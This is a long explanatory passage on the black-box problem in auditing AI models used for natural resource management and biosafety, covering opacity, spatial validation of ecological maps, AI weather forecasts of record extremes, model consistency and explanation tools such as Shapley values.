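# The black-box problem in auditing AI models used for natural resource management and biosafety decisions

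## What is the black-box problem in environmental and biosafety decisions?

Public agencies, conservation groups and companies now use artificial intelligence (AI) models to map forests, count animals, forecast floods and design biological sequences. These models use rules learned from data to turn an input, such as a satellite image, into an output, such as a forest map. A model is a black box if the people who rely on it cannot inspect or understand how it produces its output. The black-box problem arises when an official has to act on such an output. The official may revoke a permit or allow a modified organism to be released into a field, even though nobody can fully explain one of the steps that led to the decision.

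Biosafety means preventing organisms, especially genetically modified ones, from accidentally harming health or the environment, as when a regulator reviews a field trial of an engineered crop. Biosecurity means preventing the deliberate misuse of biological materials and knowledge, as when a company screens DNA orders for dangerous sequences.

Environmental modellers were discussing black boxes before the current wave of AI. *Black Boxes and the Role of Modeling in Environmental Policy Making* (2021) traces the term to empirical models that relate inputs to outputs without assumptions about what happens in between. These are usually contrasted with process-based models, which scientists build from stated physical or biological equations. But the paper points out that process-based models have also become hard to follow because they now include so many interacting processes. Either kind of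 model can be more or less opaque, depending on who examines it.

### One decision, from satellite to signature

Consider an invented case with a real first step. A customs officer must decide whether to admit a shipment of cocoa, which may not come from land that lost its forest after 2020. (The European Union's law on deforestation-free products has given forest maps a part in trade of this kind.)

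AlphaEarth Foundations, which Google DeepMind released in 2025, is a foundation model, meaning a large model trained on broad data that others then adapt to many tasks. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEarth Foundations helps map our planet in unprecedented detail* (2025), it draws on dozens of public sources, including optical images, radar, laser mapping and climate simulations, to produce a compact summary of every 10-by-10-metre square of land. The summary, called an embedding, is a list of 64 numbers per square per year. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization already uses these embeddings, and the Brazilian mapping network MapBiomas has been testing them.

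In the invented case, a mapping firm uses the embeddings to train a smaller program to sort squares into forest and other land. This program classifies part of the farm as forest in 2020 and as other land in 2023. Another program combines that change with the supplier's record and the region's history into a risk score of 82 out of 100. Any score above 70 means refusal, so the officer signs the refusal.

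When the exporter asks why, the officer can point to the score. The vendor of the scoring program could reveal, if it chose to, that the score depended mostly on the forest map. The mapping firm can show that the 64 numbers changed between the two years, but not what caused the change. In an ordinary satellite image, each band records a physical quantity, such as reflected red light, so an expert could argue about what it means. Google's documentation describes the 64 numbers as dimensionless and "not independently interpretable". They encode conditions around the square as well as in it, so a neighbour's clearing could conceivably have changed them. Pruning the farm's own shade trees could have changed them too. To find out, somebody would have to visit the farm or find older photographs.

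Even identifying the model takes some work. The published AlphaEarth embeddings come from version 2.1, but the paper's accuracy figures are for version 2.0, so anyone who quotes those figures in the cocoa case is describing a slightly different model. For version 2.1, the developers enlarged the training set from over 8.4 million to over 10.1 million image sequences and added a map of US cropland as a training target. Google reports that these changes did not notably affect measured performance. It also attaches the version number to every image, so an investigator can find out which version was used for a disputed map.

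### Three sources of opacity

Jenna Burrell's *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016) distinguishes three reasons why people cannot see how an algorithm reaches its results: secrecy, lack of expertise, and complexity that even specialists cannot understand. The cocoa case includes an example of each.

The risk score is opaque because the vendor keeps its formula secret. The formula itself might be a ten-line sum, simple enough for a non-specialist to follow. Such secrecy is common in this field. *Identifying conservation technology needs, barriers, and opportunities* lists proprietary silos among the reasons commercial technology is a poor fit for conservation. In principle, this is also the easiest kind of opacity to fix, since a contract clause or a court order can require a company to disclose its formula.

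The officer lacks the expertise to read the code, so publishing it would not help. Scientists face a similar problem. *Perspectives in machine learning for wildlife conservation* argues that analysing large ecological datasets has become so complex that no single ecologist can be expected to have all the necessary skills. Training and hiring help, but slowly. *Black Boxes and the Role of Modeling* favours involving the people affected in the modelling. Its example is a model of fisheries discards, the unwanted catch that European rules now oblige boats to land. Fishers indicate where they expect unwanted catch, and the model combines their beliefs with observed data to map probable discards. The mathematics stays a black box to the fishers, but they can see that the model uses their knowledge. This makes the map more credible to them, and perhaps better informed. However, fishers who helped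 make the map could trust it even if it were wrong.

The obstacle with the embeddings is complexity. Google has described the input data and released the embeddings under a licence that lets anyone reuse them. The University of Illinois explains that a learning algorithm compresses all the sensor data for a square into 64 channels with as little overlap as possible, which makes the channels harder to interpret because each one mixes many measurements. Google's table describes each channel only by its place in the list, so even a hydrologist with machine learning expertise and full access to the dataset would not find an entry for "canopy cover".

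All these kinds of opacity can affect a single decision, and fixing one does little to fix the others. If a court ordered the vendor to publish its scoring formula, for example, the exporter could read the formula, but its main input would still be a map that nobody can explain.

### How a network learns, and why its weights explain so little

AlphaEarth is a neural network, a program made of very many simple sums. The smallest possible version has a single unit. Say it has to decide whether a square is forest from two measurements, the share of near-infrared light (n) and the share of red light (r) that the surface reflects:

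p = σ(w₁n + w₂r + b)

Here w₁ and w₂ are the weights, b is an offset, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so that p can serve as the probability of forest. The weights start out arbitrary. In training, the computer takes a square whose true label y someone already knows (1 for forest, 0 for anything else), calculates p, and corrects each weight:

w ← w + η(y − p)x

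where x is the measurement that the weight multiplies and η is a small step size. The bigger the error, the bigger the correction.

Suppose a forest square reflects 40% of near-infrared light and 5% of red, and a bare soil square reflects 30% and 25%. If the unit's initial errors on the two squares are equal in size, training on the forest square raises w₁ and w₂ in proportion to 0.40 and 0.05, and training on the soil square lowers them in proportion to 0.30 and 0.25. The net effect is to raise w₁, the near-infrared weight, and lower w₂, the red weight. After thousands of squares, the unit has learned that leaves reflect near-infrared light and absorb red, a rule remote-sensing specialists know well. The unit learned this rule without a programmer writing it in, and anyone can read it from the two weights.

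Individual weights stop being easy to interpret as the network grows. A working network has layers of units that feed other units, with millions of weights or more. Backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and each weight is then adjusted slightly to reduce it. But a weight deep inside the network multiplies the output of another unit, which already combines the outputs of other units, rather than a named input such as red light. A weight of 0.37 there means only that an increase in one unnamed quantity slightly raises another.

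There is also a mathematical reason not to look for meaning in single weights. If the 100 units in a layer are reordered along with their connections, the table of weights changes but the network still gives the same output for every input. A layer of that size has 100! equivalent orderings, about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷. What the network has learned lies in the pattern of weights as a whole. The full table of weights is still useful to an auditor, who can use it to run the model and experiment on it, but it does not give a reason for any particular output.

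### What counts as a check

If a model's weights don't explain its outputs, one alternative is to compare those outputs with ground truth, meaning direct measurements of the world, such as those from field plots or river gauges. Validation is testing whether a model's outputs match the world well enough for a given use. The use matters because a map that estimates a country's total forest area very well may be poor evidence about one farm. Developers don't always test models under the conditions of use. *Eyes in the Wild and Minds in the Loop*, a review of 201 studies of AI for wildlife cameras, found that only 62% tested their models beyond the data they were trained on.

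Interpretability is the study of how a model's internal workings produce its outputs, so it aims to find the missing reasons directly. An audit is broader than validation or interpretability. It is a structured check of a model against stated requirements by someone other than its developer. In the cocoa case, an auditor might repeat the validation but also ask which version of the model made the map and who set the refusal threshold at 70.

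Even when a map of forest clearing performs well in validation, each flagged farm still needs an explanation, because most of the flagged farms may have cleared nothing. If 200 of 10,000 farms cleared forest and a map classifies 95% of each group correctly, it flags 190 of those 200 farms, along with 490 of the other 9,800. Of the 680 flagged farms, 72% did nothing wrong. The map's 95% accuracy doesn't help the owner of one of those farms, who needs evidence about that particular farm. A black-box model provides none beyond its classification.

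### Four roles for a model

How much opacity matters depends on what the model is used for. Some models take measurements. *Artificial intelligence and decision support in applied ecology* (Ammar, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes how the British Bat Survey uses an algorithm called BatDetect2 to identify species from sound recordings that volunteers collect. Other models make predictions, and Steven Bachman and colleagues (2024) used one to estimate the extinction risk of the world's flowering plants, most of which no expert has assessed. Others recommend actions, such as CAPTAIN, a research program by Daniele Silvestro and colleagues (2022) that proposes which areas to protect on a limited budget. Still others produce drafts or designs. *Thinking Outside the Black Box* describes how ecologists can use generative AI to collate information and write code for their analyses, and in 2025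 researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used a model called Evo to write genomes for working viruses that infect bacteria.

The roles differ in what a checker can compare the output with. They can check a measurement now by visiting the site. To check a prediction, they have to wait for the event or settle for a test on past data. A recommendation is harder to check because it includes a value judgement, such as how much money a rare species is worth, which fieldwork cannot settle. The auditor therefore has to examine the goal that the developers gave the program as well as its accuracy. In a long draft, any sentence may contain an error, and the only full test of a designed organism is to build it.

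A model's role can also change without anyone changing its code. In the cocoa case, the score of 82 was a prediction until somebody set the threshold at 70. After that it served as a recommendation, and a busy officer may well have treated it as the decision.

### The argument of Jarić and colleagues

In August 2026 the ecologist Ivan Jarić of the University of Paris-Saclay and an international team published "The black-box future of ecology and conservation" in *BioScience*. According to ThePrint's *AI is helping biodiversity research. Scientists can't see behind the algorithms* (2026), they define a black box broadly, as any system that the people relying on it cannot independently inspect, evaluate, reproduce or even understand.

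The black-box problem extends well beyond AI. The University of Exeter's *Scientists increasingly depend on 'black-box' tools they cannot control or fully understand*, an account from one team member's home institution, lists large language models (the systems behind chatbots), other AI, and satellite products with proprietary processing. It also includes some animal trackers, which provide finished positions without the raw data. Search engines and social media, which researchers mine for sightings and attitudes, run on hidden algorithms and changing policies. Private survey companies often give little information about how they choose respondents or whether AI agents have interfered with the answers.

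The team names commercial secrecy and technical complexity among the causes. Co-author Karen Anderson says the complexity can leave even some developers struggling to understand their own tools. The team also names pressure to publish, growing datasets and the urgency of environmental crises. These three factors explain why researchers put up with opaque tools, not why the tools are opaque, and they would persist even if every company opened its code.

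The proposed remedies include open-source software and hardware wherever possible, careful records of training data, versions, settings and limitations, and regulation to give researchers access to online platforms. Most of these address secrecy. Two further proposals, benchmarking proprietary tools against transparent datasets and comparing the results of several methods, work even when a model's inner workings remain hidden. Both are limited by another problem the team raises. According to ThePrint, monitoring data tend to come from accessible places, wealthy countries and popular species. Two models trained on the same skewed records can therefore agree and both be wrong.

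The team also wants human oversight to stay central, arguing that a study's authors must answer for errors their tools introduce. Responsibility alone does not give those authors a way to find the errors, and the team accepts that all of these remedies may fail for some black boxes.

### The case for using the tools anyway

The models are still useful. Sensors collect far more data than people can go through, and for many questions the realistic alternative to an opaque answer is a set of recordings that nobody has listened to. Beery (2026), in *AI & Ecology*, hopes that by 2035 AI systems will not only sort data faster but also help to synthesise literature, test hypotheses and improve the design of experiments, while scientists supply context, verification and ethical judgement. Beery acknowledges that this requires solving much harder problems than pattern recognition.

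Ammar and colleagues, 21 authors from universities, conservation charities and the British government's nature agency, review the benefits of AI by field. Image models find, count and identify animals, and those trained on a large collection need less hand-labelling when used in a new place. Acoustic models extend monitoring to species that are hard to see, and to gunshots and vehicles. Satellite models track changes in land use almost as they happen. In early controlled trials, language models matched experts at finding information, although off-the-shelf use remains unreliable. Software platforms let people who cannot program do work that used to need a specialist. Ammar and colleagues support these tools conditionally and stress that their roadmap is not a call for wider adoption.

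Their main example is the bat survey, which shows how an organisation can build a checkable process around a model that few of its users understand. Volunteers put out recorders, and BatDetect2 labels the calls. The organisers set its thresholds to miss fewer bats, accepting more false alarms, and then have ecologists review the doubtful calls and the rare or difficult species. The corrected labels become training data. Ecologists can check the labels because they can examine the recordings themselves without knowing how the network reached its answer. Nobody can check the 64 numbers for a cocoa farm this way. The bat survey also has lower stakes, since its detections feed national population indicators and are not used for enforcement.

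One of the paper's authors works for the Bat Conservation Trust, which processes and verifies the survey's results, so this is partly an insider's description. The paper also doesn't report how many of the model's mistakes the ecologists catch, or how many remain in the calls that BatDetect2 labels with confidence and nobody reviews.

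## Why can a model with high test accuracy still fail in the field?

A test score measures accuracy only on the kind of examples in the test. Developers usually collect examples with known answers, set aside a random share (often a tenth), train the model on the rest, and then check its answers on the reserved share. In cross-validation, they repeat this until every share, or fold, has served once as the test set. The score is a good guide to performance in the field if the inputs there resemble the collected examples. If they don't, there is a distribution shift, which is a difference between the conditions in which the model was trained and those in which it is used.

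A test can miss differences between the training area and the field because nearby places tend to be alike, a pattern called spatial autocorrelation. Two forest plots a kilometre apart usually share their rainfall, soil and much of their logging history. If a crew measures fifty plots in one valley and randomly reserves five for testing, each test plot will have training plots close by. A model can then score well by learning the conditions of that valley, but still map an unmeasured valley poorly.

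A small calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a quantity y is the sum of a regional effect r and local noise e, each with a variance of 0.5, so that y has a variance of 1. A common measure of accuracy is

R² = 1 − (mean squared error ÷ variance of y)

A perfect model has an R² of 1, and a model that always predicts the overall average has an R² of 0. Suppose a model has memorised only the average of each training region. Under a random split, every test plot lies in one of those regions, so the model gets r right and misses only e. Its mean squared error is 0.5 and its R² is 0.5. In an unseen region, it has no regional average to use. If it predicts the overall average instead, it misses both r and e, so the error is 1 and R² is 0. If it treats the new region as one of the training regions, that region's effect adds to the error, which rises to 1.5, and R² falls to −0.5.

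### Forest biomass in central Africa

Real forests can behave much like this example. *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models* (Ploton, Mortier and colleagues, 2020) tested a model of aboveground biomass, the weight of living trees per hectare, which governments and scientists use to estimate how much carbon a forest holds. For ground truth, the team had an unusually large dataset of 11.8 million trees that logging companies had measured in more than 190,000 plots across five countries. They converted the measurements to biomass per square kilometre and trained a random forest, a program that averages many decision trees, on nine satellite variables and 27 variables for climate, terrain and soil.

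Ploton and colleagues first tested the model with random ten-fold cross-validation. It reached an R² of 0.53 (calculated as a squared correlation, which cannot fall below zero), with a typical error of 56.5 tonnes per hectare. They then divided the data into 44 geographic clusters and tested the model on clusters it had not been trained on. R² fell to 0.14 and the typical error rose to 77.5 tonnes per hectare. Predicting the average everywhere gives an error of 82 tonnes per hectare, so the satellite and climate data reduced the error by about 5%.

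Biomass in these forests is correlated over roughly 120 kilometres, and some test squares in the clusters still had training squares within that range. For a stricter test, the team took one test square at a time and deleted every training square within a chosen radius of it. R² was 0.50 with no deletion, about 0.15 with a radius of 50 kilometres, and practically zero beyond 100 kilometres.

The team also tested a second model that received only each square's coordinates, and it did about as well as the original at every distance. The satellite and climate variables were distinctive enough to locate a square to within about 25 kilometres. In effect, the original model had used them to locate each square and predict its biomass from that of its neighbours. A routine check for leftover spatial patterns in the model's errors revealed no problem.

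Ploton and colleagues suspect the same flaw in two widely used maps of tropical forest carbon, which show opposite patterns in central Africa, but they could not prove it because the mapmakers had never released the locations of their reference data. They don't claim that the maps are necessarily wrong, and they note that other ways of using the satellite signal might work better. Their result is therefore strong evidence against one way of testing maps, but it is weaker evidence about any particular map. The result also extends beyond trees. For a global map of soil nematodes with a reported R² of 0.86 from 73 predictors, they obtained 0.8 from coordinates alone.

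### The dispute over spatial cross-validation

After results like these, many ecologists adopted spatial cross-validation, which tests a model on regions kept apart from its training regions. Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) objected in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* that this method can underestimate accuracy as badly as random cross-validation overestimates it.

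A simulation compared the error that each testing method estimated with a model's true error. It treated an existing biomass map of a 928-by-1,642-kilometre part of the Amazon basin as the truth, so the model's error over the whole map could be calculated. Each run drew 500 training squares from the map and built a model from them, with 500 runs for each of three sampling patterns. When the training squares were spread evenly or at random, random cross-validation estimated the error almost correctly and spatial cross-validation overestimated it. When the squares were clustered, random cross-validation underestimated the error, while the spatial methods still overestimated it. Deleting all training data near each test square, as Ploton and colleagues had done, led to severe overestimates in every case.

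If plots cover a whole region, nearly every square on the finished map has a plot nearby. A test that removes all plots within 350 kilometres of each test site, the radius in this simulation, therefore makes prediction much harder than it is when the map is used. Wadoux and colleagues recommend a probability sample instead, with new test sites drawn at random from the whole mapped area, each with a known chance of selection. This gives an unbiased estimate of the map's accuracy however alike neighbouring places are, because the sites are chosen without regard to where the training plots lie. But crews must visit every selected site, which may be unaffordable in a roadless forest.

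Both camps found that random testing overstates the accuracy of maps built from clustered plots, as ecological maps usually are. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, argue that most mapping tasks fall somewhere between filling small gaps and extending into new territory. They propose measuring how far each square on the map lies from its nearest training plot, then choosing folds so that the test plots lie about as far from theirs. When they reran the Amazon simulation, this method gave reliable accuracy estimates for random, patchy and clustered plots. It still overestimated accuracy when the model had to map an entirely separate region, because no split of the existing plots could reproduce that separation.

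Random cross-validation measures accuracy close to existing plots. Spatial cross-validation measures accuracy at a distance from them, and the matched version estimates average accuracy over one particular map. Only a probability sample measures the map's accuracy directly. These estimates can differ widely even in less extreme cases than central Africa. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (Meyer, Milà and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of plant species richness in South America that scored an R² of 0.71 in random testing and 0.47 in matched testing. An auditor given only the 0.71 can't interpret it without knowing where the training plots were.

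### Mapping where a model applies

Even a sound estimate of average accuracy hides variation from place to place, and an official usually has to decide about one place. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, devised a way to mark the parts of a map where a model's tested accuracy should hold, which they call the area of applicability. Chemists had long used the term domain of applicability for the corresponding range of inputs.

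The method starts by putting all input variables on a common scale and multiplying each by its importance in the model, so that a difference in rainfall counts for more than a difference in slope if the model depends more on rainfall. For a new square k, the computer then finds d, the distance to the most similar training point. This is a distance between conditions, not between places on the ground. Dividing by the average distance between training points gives a dissimilarity index:

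DI(k) = d(k, nearest training point) ÷ average distance between training points

In an example from the paper, a new square is 2.46 units from the nearest training point, and the average distance between training points is 2.29, so the index is 1.07. The square therefore differs more from its closest match than two training points typically differ from each other.

To set a limit on dissimilarity, the computer calculates the same index for every training point, comparing each only with points outside its own fold, and takes the 95th percentile of those values. The map-maker then greys out any square above the limit. Meyer and Pebesma tested this on 972 simulated mapping tasks with known answers. For squares within the limit, the real error matched the cross-validation error almost exactly on average. It was considerably higher for squares above the limit.

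A model's own uncertainty estimate is a poor guide to whether it will work in the field. Meyer and Pebesma show that the usual uncertainty range of a random forest, which reflects how much its trees' predictions differ, can stay the same width even for conditions far outside the training data. The trees may give similar predictions for a mountain range even if all of the training plots were in lowlands.

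The area where a model's reported accuracy applies depends on how the developer tested the model. With random cross-validation folds, each training point has a close match in another fold, so the developer can report high accuracy, but only for a small area. Separating the folds lowers the reported accuracy and enlarges the area to which it applies. Reporting a high score for the whole map combines the accuracy from random folds with the larger area from separated folds, which neither test supports.

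A single isolated training point is enough for the index to count similar squares as familiar, so Meyer, Milà and colleagues suggest also reporting how many training points lie nearby. The index covers only the variables in the model. If two forests have similar rainfall, slope and satellite colour but one was logged in the 1980s, the index can't distinguish them. It is attractive to auditors because they can use it without understanding the model's inner workings, but they need the training data, which developers often don't share.

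### Shortcuts

The biomass model's use of climate variables to identify locations is an example of shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but is not reliably linked to it elsewhere. Meyer and colleagues compare this to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its owner's unintended signals.

Their plant-richness model shows that random testing can miss a shortcut. They reduced its 11 predictors to five, keeping those that helped it predict distant sites. R² rose from 0.47 to 0.52 in matched testing but stayed at 0.71 in random testing, so a developer who relied on random testing would have had no reason to drop the six predictors that were making the map worse.

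In images, the shortcut is often the background. The best-known demonstration in ecology is *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), by Sara Beery, Grant Van Horn and Pietro Perona, who used photographs from twenty wildlife cameras. Each camera stays in one spot and photographs the same rocks and bushes thousands of times. If most of one camera's pictures show coyotes, a model can learn to associate that background with coyotes. The models classified new pictures from the training cameras very well, but their error rate more than doubled on pictures from other cameras. The paper also showed that a recognition system that found cows on pasture failed to find them on a beach.

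Those models are now outdated. Ammar and colleagues report that newer image models need less hand-labelling, which suggests that the gap has narrowed. But a user who still has to label some local pictures can't assume that it has closed, and many of the studies reviewed in *Eyes in the Wild and Minds in the Loop* never measured it. Users can measure it by labelling a few hundred pictures from each new site and counting the model's mistakes. This is easy with photographs because a person can see the animal.

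### Record-breaking weather

Distribution shift can also happen over time. A warming climate produces temperatures that don't appear in any training record, and forecasters disagree about how well AI models handle them.

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with the main physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The study defined a record as any value beyond the 1979–2017 extreme for the same place and calendar month. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

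The AI models were mostly more accurate than the physics-based forecast across all weather, but for record-breaking events the physics-based forecast was more accurate at nearly every lead time, most clearly in the first few days. The AI models predicted too few records, and their errors grew the further the weather went beyond the previous record. Zhang describes the models in the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes* as behaving "as if they had an implicit ceiling". The models also tended to fail on the same events, so checking one against another would have helped a forecaster little.

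By October 2026 two other teams had challenged the interpretation. Suppose that Thursday's high is equally likely to be 38°C or 42°C, and the local record is 41°C. Developers trained these AI models to minimise squared error, so the best forecast is the average, 40°C. If Thursday reaches 42°C, that forecast is two degrees too low and misses the record, even though it was the best possible forecast by the measure used in training. On days when records fall, such forecasts will therefore tend to be too low. The physics-based forecast is a single simulated future, not an average, so it can reach 42°C. Zhang and colleagues knew that selecting events by outcome causes problems, so they also checked the cases in which a forecast, not the observation, exceeded the record. The physics-based model still did better. That check addresses the selection of events, but it still compares an average with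 a single run.

A fairer comparison uses ensembles, sets of forecasts that represent a range of possible outcomes. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes*, tested two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, against the European Centre's physics-based ensemble for 2022. They scored each ensemble on the squared difference between the probability it gave to a record and what happened. For forecasts three days ahead, the AI ensembles' scores were 24% and 21% better than the physics-based ensemble's. Between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11% to 21% for WeatherGen.

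Part of this improvement doesn't require AI forecasting. When Wessel and colleagues applied a standard statistical correction to the physics-based ensemble, the share of records it missed fell to between 9% and 16%. The corrected ensemble still gave less accurate probabilities than the AI models, and it predicted records too often.

Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, reached a similar conclusion with four AI ensembles and forecasts of two to ten days. The AI models did better on heat and cold records at almost every lead time. As the records became more extreme, their advantage grew for heat but shrank for wind. Even the older single-forecast models may have the potential to be more accurate than their raw output suggests. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) reports that GraphCast has greater potential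 accuracy on records than the physics-based forecast, under a score designed to compare the two fairly.

Some AI models can now forecast heat beyond their training records. But the narrower finding of Zhang and colleagues still matters, because a single number from one of the models they tested will tend to understate a record. The evidence is thinner for floods and storms. Zhang and colleagues left out rainfall because the reference data for it are poor, and Wessel and colleagues regard tropical cyclones and extreme rain as open questions.

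How well a model scores also depends on the data it is tested against. Both teams relied mainly on gridded reconstructions, which combine observations with a physics-based model, rather than on thermometer readings. For 2022, one reconstruction contains 622,799 heat records and another 795,818, but they share only 317,268. The AI ensembles that Wessel and colleagues tested clearly beat the physics-based ensemble against one reconstruction, but the results were mixed against the other. The team therefore turned to 5,778 weather stations, where the AI ensembles again did better. Yet about half of the station records were hotter than anything in the AI ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics-based one. Some of those misses may arise because a forecast for a grid square about 25 kilometres wide smooths out the local peaks that farmers and fire crews have to cope with.

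### Right once and right every time

Even when inputs don't change between the test and the field, general-purpose AI models can give different answers to the same input. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured this in *Humanity's First Exam* with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The team put each question to 18 models six times.

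Suppose a model answers a question correctly five times out of six, for an accuracy of 83%. Only five of the 15 ways to pick four of those answers avoid the wrong one, so the chance that four answers picked at random are all correct is 33%. Kelly and colleagues require four correct answers to each of the four variants. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 85.8% under this stricter consistency rule. The rule can also reveal large differences between models with similar single-try scores. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on consistency.

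About half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the rest from answers that varied between runs. Repeating a question exposes only the varying answers. Asking a second model may not expose the consistent errors, because models often failed the same question. In one family of four variants, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant while mostly solving the other three. This weakens the case for comparing the results of several methods, as Jarić and colleagues propose, at least where the methods are similar models.

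Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, with miscounted objects alone making up 23%. These errors should worry anyone who asks a general chatbot to count animals in photographs, though the exam did not include specialised wildlife detectors. Shortcuts also accounted for 8% of wrong answers, in which the model solved a familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise and ignored the detail that the examiners had changed.

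These percentages don't carry over directly to office work. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, which makes the exam harder for models than a random set of easy questions. People got 90.8% of the original questions right, but each person answered only once, so there is no human figure for consistency. Even so, small error rates add up in any long task. If a model drafting an environmental review makes 100 separate judgements and gets each right 97.8% of the time, the best single-try score in the exam, the draft has about an 11% chance of containing no errors, assuming errors are independent.

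### When there is nothing to compare with

All of these tests need a known answer, and for some of the most consequential uses nobody has one.

Rare events leave few independent cases. The hundreds of thousands of heat records in a single year come from far fewer separate heatwaves, because one heatwave can break records in thousands of neighbouring grid squares for days. Collecting data from more grid squares doesn't help much, because testing whether a model can handle the next heatwave requires separate events.

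Other gaps are geographic. *Machine learning-based global maps of ecological variables and the challenge of assessing them* (Meyer and Pebesma, 2022) points out that the field data behind global maps come mostly from intensively studied areas of Europe and North America. If all the plots lie in a few clusters, no way of splitting them into training and test sets can show how well the model performs far away. The paper recommends that map-makers grey out areas too far from the data to assess. Many don't, and the errors spread into later maps. Researchers used modelled climate data to make a global soil map, which others then used to map nematodes and land suitable for new forest. Each team treated the previous estimates as measurements. A regulator at the end of such a chain, perhaps one checking a forest map under a trade law, may be unable to find out which inputs were measured.

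Some predictions may take decades to check, such as whether a plant species is at risk of extinction or how much carbon a new plantation will store. By then the developers will probably have replaced the model several times, so the result will apply to a version that nobody uses. In the meantime, auditors have to rely on early signs, such as a shrinking population or the growth of young trees, and assume that these track the eventual outcome.

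Acting on a model's output can also prevent anyone from finding out whether it was correct. If a regulator refuses a field trial because a model predicts that an engineered plant will spread, no one observes whether the plant would have spread. The regulator can therefore discover its mistakes only in the trials it allows. To measure how often it wrongly refuses trials, it would have to allow some despite a prediction of spread, which is hard to justify when the possible harm is irreversible.

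## What can explanation tools such as Shapley values tell an auditor?

An auditor who has no measurements to compare with a model's output can instead try to find out which inputs produced it. A prediction that a plant will thrive on a mountain looks less credible if it depends mostly on the distance to the nearest road. Explanation tools estimate which inputs influenced a trained model's output. Many do this by changing the inputs and recording how the output changes, so an auditor who can run the model can use them without seeing its weights.

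Ecologists often use these tools with species distribution models, which use data such as climate, soil and terrain to predict where a species can live. One popular tool is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its members.

### Dividing the credit

For a model, the inputs are the team and the output is the winnings. For example, a model might score how suitable a site is for an alpine plant using only elevation and temperature. Its average output over all sites is 0.2, and its output for one site is 0.7, so there is a difference of 0.5 to explain. Suppose the expected output is 0.6 if we know only this site's elevation, and also 0.6 if we know only its temperature.

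If elevation comes first, it adds 0.4 and temperature then adds 0.1. In the opposite order, temperature adds 0.4 and elevation adds 0.1. The Shapley value is the average over all orders, so each input gets (0.4 + 0.1) ÷ 2 = 0.25, and the two credits add up to 0.5. For any number of inputs, the credit of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! ÷ |F|! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

F is the full set of inputs, and the sum runs over every subset S that leaves out i. v(S) is the expected output when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i, which is always ½ when there are two inputs.

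Shapley's rule is the only one that meets all of several fairness conditions. For example, the credits add up to the whole difference, and an input that never contributes gets nothing. Researchers were already using the rule to explain machine learning models when *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) combined it with several other explanation methods under the name SHAP and introduced new ways to estimate the values. Estimates are necessary because the number of subsets doubles with every added input. A model with 61 inputs has about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ subsets, so the software usually tries only a sample.

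### What does it mean to know only the elevation?

The alpine plant model can't run on elevation alone. When a site's own temperature is treated as unknown, someone has to choose which temperatures to give the model instead, and the two usual choices can produce different Shapley values.

The conditional version averages over the temperatures of sites at the same elevation. Suppose the model ignores elevation and uses only temperature, so that knowing the temperature alone gives 0.7. High sites tend to be cold, so knowing only the elevation may still give 0.6. Elevation's credit is then half of (0.6 − 0.2) + (0.7 − 0.7), or 0.2, and temperature's is 0.3, so elevation gets 40% of the credit even though the model never uses it. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a starker example, in which two inputs always match and the model ignores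 one of them, but the conditional version gives both the same credit.

The interventional version draws temperatures from all sites, whatever their elevation. With only the elevation known, the model's average output is then still the overall average of 0.2, so elevation gets no credit and temperature gets the full 0.5. But this version runs the model on combinations that don't occur in nature, such as a 3,000-metre summit with the temperature of a valley floor. If a model does use both inputs, its credits will depend partly on outputs far outside its domain of applicability, where nobody has tested it.

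Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between interventional and conditional Shapley values depends on the question. In one experiment, they changed loan applicants' details in the order each version ranked them. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk of default much faster, because it identified inputs the model used. In another, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and trained a model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. The conditional version found more of the 40 genes.

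An auditor examining a particular model will therefore usually want the interventional version. The conditional version can still help reveal indirect dependence. If a permit model is not allowed to use land ownership, for instance, conditional values could show that its outputs track ownership through other inputs, although a simple correlation check might show the same. Specialists still disagree about which version should be the default, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the choice between them as often the most consequential one in a Shapley analysis. A table of Shapley values is hard to interpret if it doesn't state which version was used.

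### Three other tools

LIME explains one output with a simple local model. It makes many slightly altered copies of the case, runs the black box on each, and fits a linear formula to the results, giving the closest copies the most weight. The slopes of that formula are the explanation. They can change with the definition of "close", which the user has to choose.

A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average output changes with one input. To draw one for temperature, an analyst sets every site in the data to 5°C, leaves the other inputs alone and averages the outputs, then repeats this for 6°C, 7°C and so on. Because temperature and elevation are correlated, this creates unrealistic sites, such as summits with valley temperatures. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), a survey, calls such plots unsuitable for correlated inputs.

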